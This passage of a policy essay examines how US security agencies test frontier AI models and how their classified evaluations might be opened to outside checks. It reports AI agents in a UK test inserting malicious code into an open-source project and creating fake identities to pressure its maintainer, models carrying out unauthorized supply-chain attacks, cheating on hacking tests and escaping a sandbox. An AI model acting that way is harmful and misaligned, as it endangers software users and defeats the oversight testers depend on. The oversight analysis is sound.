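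The dispute put the NNSA's work with Anthropic in doubt, although it wasn't about the nuclear classifier. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the company's technology. There is no public sign of how the review ended. Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier alone, but without the NNSA it would have trouble knowing whether a new version still catches the right conversations.

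The dispute also hurt the Pentagon's own side. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, just after the agency had taken charge of the threshold for frontier models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. White House officials had tried to preserve the agency's access, and The Decoder describes a contract that would have let it use Anthropic's models, but not on Americans' data. But Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reports that the company was still fighting the designation in September, and lost.

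A civilian testing center might have avoided the original quarrel, because it doesn't want the model for weapons. But it might still have faced the consequences, since the president's order also covered civilian agencies. The president had no authority over Britain's institute, which is a practical reason for governments to keep more than one good testing center.

### Who should have the expertise?

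By the end of October 2026, Leicht had come to think that AI would inevitably move into national security after all. He argues that AI developers depend on chips, data centers and government goodwill, so the government can control them much more easily than it could control encryption software. He also thinks some control is justified, because the models can now carry out serious attacks and weaker developers will eventually catch up.

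Leicht still doesn't want intelligence agencies to be in charge alone. Once the government classifies information about AI, the agencies can claim that only they know enough to make decisions, and nobody outside can test the claim. He would divide the work among civilian agencies, Congress and third-party evaluators. He was glad that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and he would have trusted an "underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency" much less.

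The shortage of chips supports the first half of that description. Leicht offers little evidence for the second half, and the NSA's advice on the DES tables shows that an intelligence agency can be far ahead of outside experts. But he is right that evaluators can make secrecy harder to defend by becoming better than the NSA at testing AI. If METR could show that a model deceives its users and the NSA couldn't, the agency would have little reason to demand control of that kind of test.

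This works less well for weapons tests, because outside evaluators would still need the government. METR could become the best testing organization in the world and still not know which nuclear facts are secret. The NNSA would have to check some of the answers or, as it did with Anthropic, write a list that evaluators are allowed to read.

### Where has the help gone?

Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to prepare both for enemies using AI and for people losing control of it. Most of what security agencies have visibly done addresses the first danger or supports the government's own use of AI.

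| Contribution | What it mainly deals with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Weapons knowledge | Documented, with the company's own test figures |
| TRAINS taskforce | Weapons and hacking | Its existence is documented, its results aren't |
| NSA benchmark for frontier models | Hacking | The order is public, the test's quality is unknown |
| DARPA and IARPA research | Tampering and reliability | Documented, but its value for loss of control is partly inferred |
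| October 2026 practices for AI incidents | Loss of control | Documented, but voluntary |
| Pentagon's incident-reporting system | Loss of control and misuse | Promised |
| $9 billion for chips | Mostly using AI | White House approval reported, Congress still to agree |
| Contracts of up to $200 million | Military use | Documented as ceilings |

The Energy Department has also put a lot of effort into using AI. In November 2025, Trump assigned it to lead the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, as Scientific American reports. A week later, the NNSA (2025) asked for information about "transformational" AI capabilities for national security. So the agency that supplied the clearest example of safety help was also looking for ways to use more AI itself. Buying a model isn't safety research, although people who use one every day may notice its faults.

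Congress has told the agencies to do more testing. CNAS lists three relevant sections of the 2026 defense authorization law. One requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models, another creates a senior committee on policy for advanced AI, and a third requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. These legal duties are firmer than promises in a speech, but they don't show that anyone will look for deception or resistance to human control.

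Tests of hacking ability are somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model that can't break into anything would have difficulty copying itself out of a well-guarded data center. If the NSA can show that a model lacks the skill, the company can worry less about that kind of escape. But the test doesn't show how a model with the skill would behave. In March 2026, CNAS was still urging the American testing center to make alignment a focus area, which suggests that it hadn't done so.

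Defense agencies would be especially well suited to one of the paper's suggestions, in which human testers pretend to be a misaligned model inside an agency's network. The testers would get whatever access the model normally has, such as email or a code repository, and try to do harm without setting off an alarm. This would show whether the agency's defenses could stop a deceptive model, even if the agency didn't know whether its real model was deceptive. Security agencies already run similar exercises against human spies, and they could publish the general method while keeping the gaps in their own networks secret. It is unclear whether any of them has tried it with AI.

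## Can the costs of secrecy be reduced while keeping the help?

Several proposals would open the NSA's tests of frontier models to outside checks without revealing sensitive details. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, made the most specific one in October 2026. It proposed outside assessors for the NSA's classified benchmark and public rules for choosing trusted partners.

### Who checks the NSA?

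The Federation of American Scientists reads EO 14409 as having the NSA director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models reach it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments to avoid this problem (Breaking Defense, 2026).

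The FAS would have the Defense Department name certain federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. Contractors run these centers, but each has a long-term agreement with a federal agency, which can give it access to sensitive government and company data. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 of them. The FAS suggests four:

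- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA)

These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision.

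The FAS compares this to FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. An outside assessor tests a company's security, and officials decide whether to accept the result. But FedRAMP assessors use security controls that NIST publishes, so a company that disagrees with a result can cite the relevant control. With a secret benchmark, a developer couldn't check the result and would have to trust two institutions instead of one.

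The assessors would also be less independent than they sound. Federal rules require FFRDCs to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, but the centers must fully disclose their activities to their sponsor, and a Defense Department sponsor must approve all of a center's work before it goes under contract. GAO's *Defense Research Centers* lists the NSA's research directorate as the primary sponsor of one center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That center works on cryptology, including foreign signals intelligence, according to the institute's *About IDA*. If it told the NSA that the agency's benchmark was bad, it would be criticizing its primary sponsor.

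The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the other three. They are better choices, but Sandia's history suggests that a sponsor outside the department would be better still. Sandia is also an FFRDC, and its engineers pressed the Air Force for years to make its nuclear bombs safer. The Air Force couldn't simply end Sandia's contract, because the money came through the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Energy Department.

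The FAS accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. That may be too optimistic, because Congress caps the staff time that Defense Department centers can spend on the department's work. According to Gallo, Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was well above the cap, so some work had to wait for later years, whereas an assessor of frontier models might have only 30 days. The cap doesn't cover work for other agencies, so the Commerce Department could commission the assessments, but the Pentagon would still have to approve them.

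The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new center that the Commerce Department would sponsor. Commerce's sponsorship would make the center independent of the Pentagon. NIST, part of Commerce, already sponsors a cybersecurity center that MITRE runs. That center spent $23.6 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024, more than twice CAISSI's annual budget.

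A new laboratory would need years to hire people and get them cleared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar delay for a proposed federal AI framework, which would rely on certified assessors and testing methods that don't exist yet. Putting them in place would take years.

### Who gets a model early?

The FAS also wants NIST, in consultation with the heads of the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. For example, the criteria might admit any company that runs part of the power grid or maintains software that millions of people use, if it can keep the model secure.

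Attackers would then know what kinds of organizations to target for an unreleased model. But they can guess that already, because the executive order says early access is partly for protecting critical infrastructure. The government could keep the partners' names secret.

The bigger risk is that officials would publish fair criteria but ignore them. If they still chose partners from the AI labs' customer lists, a small power company that buys its AI elsewhere could meet every criterion and never be considered. The criteria would help that company only if it could apply directly and get written reasons if it was refused.

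### Publishing the standard and a summary

In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that comes close to a public standard with secret test questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas. Civilian testers can also help publish tests on dangerous subjects. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, FedScoop, 2026).

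If the NSA published its threshold but not its tasks, it would have to keep writing new tasks as old ones leaked. The arrangement would probably fail because the published threshold would be too vague. A standard that mentions only "advanced cyber capabilities" would let the agency set the cutoff wherever it liked.

Officials can also summarize classified findings. A 2024 proposal in Just Security recommended this for the government's own AI systems, using as a model the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government requests for secret surveillance. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence must review the court's significant opinions and release as much as practicable. The released versions typically describe the surveillance, any violations of the rules and the court's legal reasoning, with some details blacked out. Under the proposal, the agency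 would publish a summary if too much were blacked out for a document to make sense.

A judge wrote those opinions, but the NSA would be summarizing its own work and could leave out whatever made it look bad. Statistics are harder to slant. The director of national intelligence publishes yearly figures on surveillance orders, and the NSA could do the same for AI by reporting how many models it tested, how many reached the threshold and how long the reviews took. Because there are so few frontier developers, a small count might identify one of them, so the agency might have to delay the figures until the models were released.

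### Expiry dates

Executive Order 13526 already requires US officials who classify information to set a date or event for declassifying it. If they set no earlier date, the information stays classified for ten years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. People who reuse classified information in a new document generally copy its date, so an AI test based on a 2020 NSA report could stay secret until 2045.

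Many AI test results could reasonably be declassified much sooner. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with abilities similar to those of the one the NSA tested within a year of the test, so keeping the score secret will then protect little.

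The rules also let officials tie declassification to an event. They could release a score when the developer releases the model, and describe a software flaw once its maker has fixed it. This would add little work beyond checking whether the event has happened. But officials can extend the deadline, and cautious ones probably would.

Members of the public can request a mandatory declassification review before a document's classification expires, but an agency can take a year to answer. That is too slow when developers replace their models every few months. The Just Security article instead proposes requiring agencies to review important documents, including studies of how well an AI system works, without waiting for a request.

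### Outsiders with clearances

Congress could also appoint outside scientists with clearances to read the full results and report publicly on whether the benchmark is sound, as Sidney Drell's panel did for nuclear weapons. They could check, for example, whether models had cheated. UK AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so the NSA's benchmark may well have the same problem.

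The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body, shows what such a panel can do. In January 2014, it published a report on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Its members had read classified files, and a majority concluded that the program lacked a sound legal basis. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The report is good evidence that cleared outsiders can judge a secret program, but because it came seven months after Edward Snowden's leak, it isn't good evidence that they will expose one.

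Officials can also get rid of a panel they dislike. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. JASON, a group of academic scientists that has advised the government on secret projects since about 1960, nearly lost its funding when the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, but the NNSA agreed to pay for it.

Congress could give an AI panel its own budget and require a public version of every report. Finding members would still be difficult, because many of the best candidates work for AI companies or aren't American citizens. Some academics would also refuse to join if they had to submit their later papers to the government for review.

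### A security institute that publishes

Another option is a civilian institute that uses classified information from the security agencies but publishes its own work by default. The United States had most of what this requires in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often gave CAISI models with weakened safeguards, the agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies could take part. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations. A month later, the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing.

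The center would also be easy to dissolve or reorganize because, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes, no law gives it permanent status. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the center with its own high-security computers. That would let it do more tests, but the White House could still block a report.

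UK AISI has kept publishing even though it took a security name and mandate in 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 did at hacking:

- **Puzzles.** It solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model had been able to complete one before April 2025.
- **A simulated company network.** It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, a job that UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.
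- **A simulated industrial site.** It failed, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the result doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial machinery.

The institute also said that nobody was defending the simulated networks and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. It advised organizations to install updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs.

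Outsiders can use this information to compare models and check developers' claims. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays UK AISI's results for a later OpenAI model, which took over the same network in 2 of 10 attempts. That is too close to Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 to rank the two models. The later comparison also lists Mythos Preview's score on expert tasks as 68.6% instead of 73%. A different set of tasks might explain this, and readers can ask about the discrepancy because both figures are public. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* uses public evidence of this kind to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities.

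#### What the institute holds back

UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview leaves out the solutions to the puzzles and the details of how the model broke in. The institute published it only after Anthropic had announced the model, and its post on GPT-6 Astra came on September 28, after OpenAI had begun releasing that model. The institute seems more guarded about biological weapons. None of the posts it listed between January 2025 and October 2026 appears to rate how much a particular frontier model could help someone make one.

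The AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' goodwill. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. A company that disliked a report could stop sharing its models. That risk hasn't kept the institute from publishing unflattering results so far. It reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

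UK AISI also publishes its own failures. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had given the AI agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 unauthorized actions. The institute disclosed the incident within a week, much faster than several AI companies had disclosed similar ones.

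#### Does a civilian department make the difference?

UK AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian department. This helps because its staff can write unclassified reports that nobody has to declassify. But being in a civilian department can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI in the US stayed in its own civilian department after the White House reportedly intervened. The White House's instruction seems to matter more.

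Ties to intelligence agencies don't explain the difference either. UK AISI has published advice jointly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

National interest may explain some of UK AISI's openness. Its most prominent reports are on models from American companies, and the British government, like the American government with Chinese models, may find it easier to publish bad news about another country's products. UK AISI's results also don't determine whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, so publishing them is less likely to cause a dispute with a developer over a release. Ministers might become less willing to publish if Britain gave the institute that power or had a frontier developer of its own to protect.

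### Turning a classified finding into a public notice

The NSA currently says very little. In August 2026, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were participating in the testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Suppose the agency tests an unreleased model called Heron, and it passes the threshold. The table shows what the agency's classified report might contain and how much of it the agency could publish.

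| Classified report | Public notice | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Heron passed on March 3 | "Heron became a covered frontier model on March 3." | The model's name, until the developer announces it |
| The threshold is 3 takeovers in 10 attempts | "The threshold is the ability to take over a company network repeatedly without human help." | The exact number, if it reveals something about the NSA's own abilities |
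| Heron succeeded in 4 of 10 valid attempts, and testers threw out 2 more because it cheated | The same | How it cheated, until testers have fixed the test |
| The target was a copy of a power company's network | "The network was a simulation with nobody defending it." | The layout and the company |
| The developer's safeguards were off | "We tested Heron without the safeguards that ordinary customers will have." | Nothing |
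| Heron used two unknown flaws in a popular router | Nothing until the maker fixes them, then "Install the router update." | How to exploit the flaws |
| The NSA uses one of those flaws to spy on a foreign ministry | Nothing | Everything |
| An intercepted message shows that foreign hackers want a similar tool | Nothing | Everything |
| Six banks and power companies will get Heron early | "Six organizations in banking and electricity have early access." | Their names |

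The agency could add that a cleared panel had read the full report and say whether the panel agreed with it. The agency could also give a date for reviewing the withheld parts.

Little in this notice would help a hacker, and AI companies have already disclosed more about their own models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra met the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, and that it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control.

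The router flaws are the hardest part. If the NSA wants to keep using one for spying, it may not tell the maker, and everyone who owns the router stays vulnerable. A public notice can't settle that conflict, and it could hint that the agency is keeping a flaw secret. If most notices said that the agency had warned the makers of flawed products, foreign governments would know to check their equipment when a notice left that out. The NSA could avoid this by leaving the subject out of every notice and announcing fixed flaws separately.

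An official with classification authority would have to approve the notice as a whole, in case its sentences together reveal something secret. The developer might also have to consent, because the framework includes a promise to protect its confidential information. The developer would probably accept the line about safeguards and oppose the one about cheating. If the framework listed the required lines in advance, neither the developer nor the NSA could bargain over the embarrassing ones after seeing the results.
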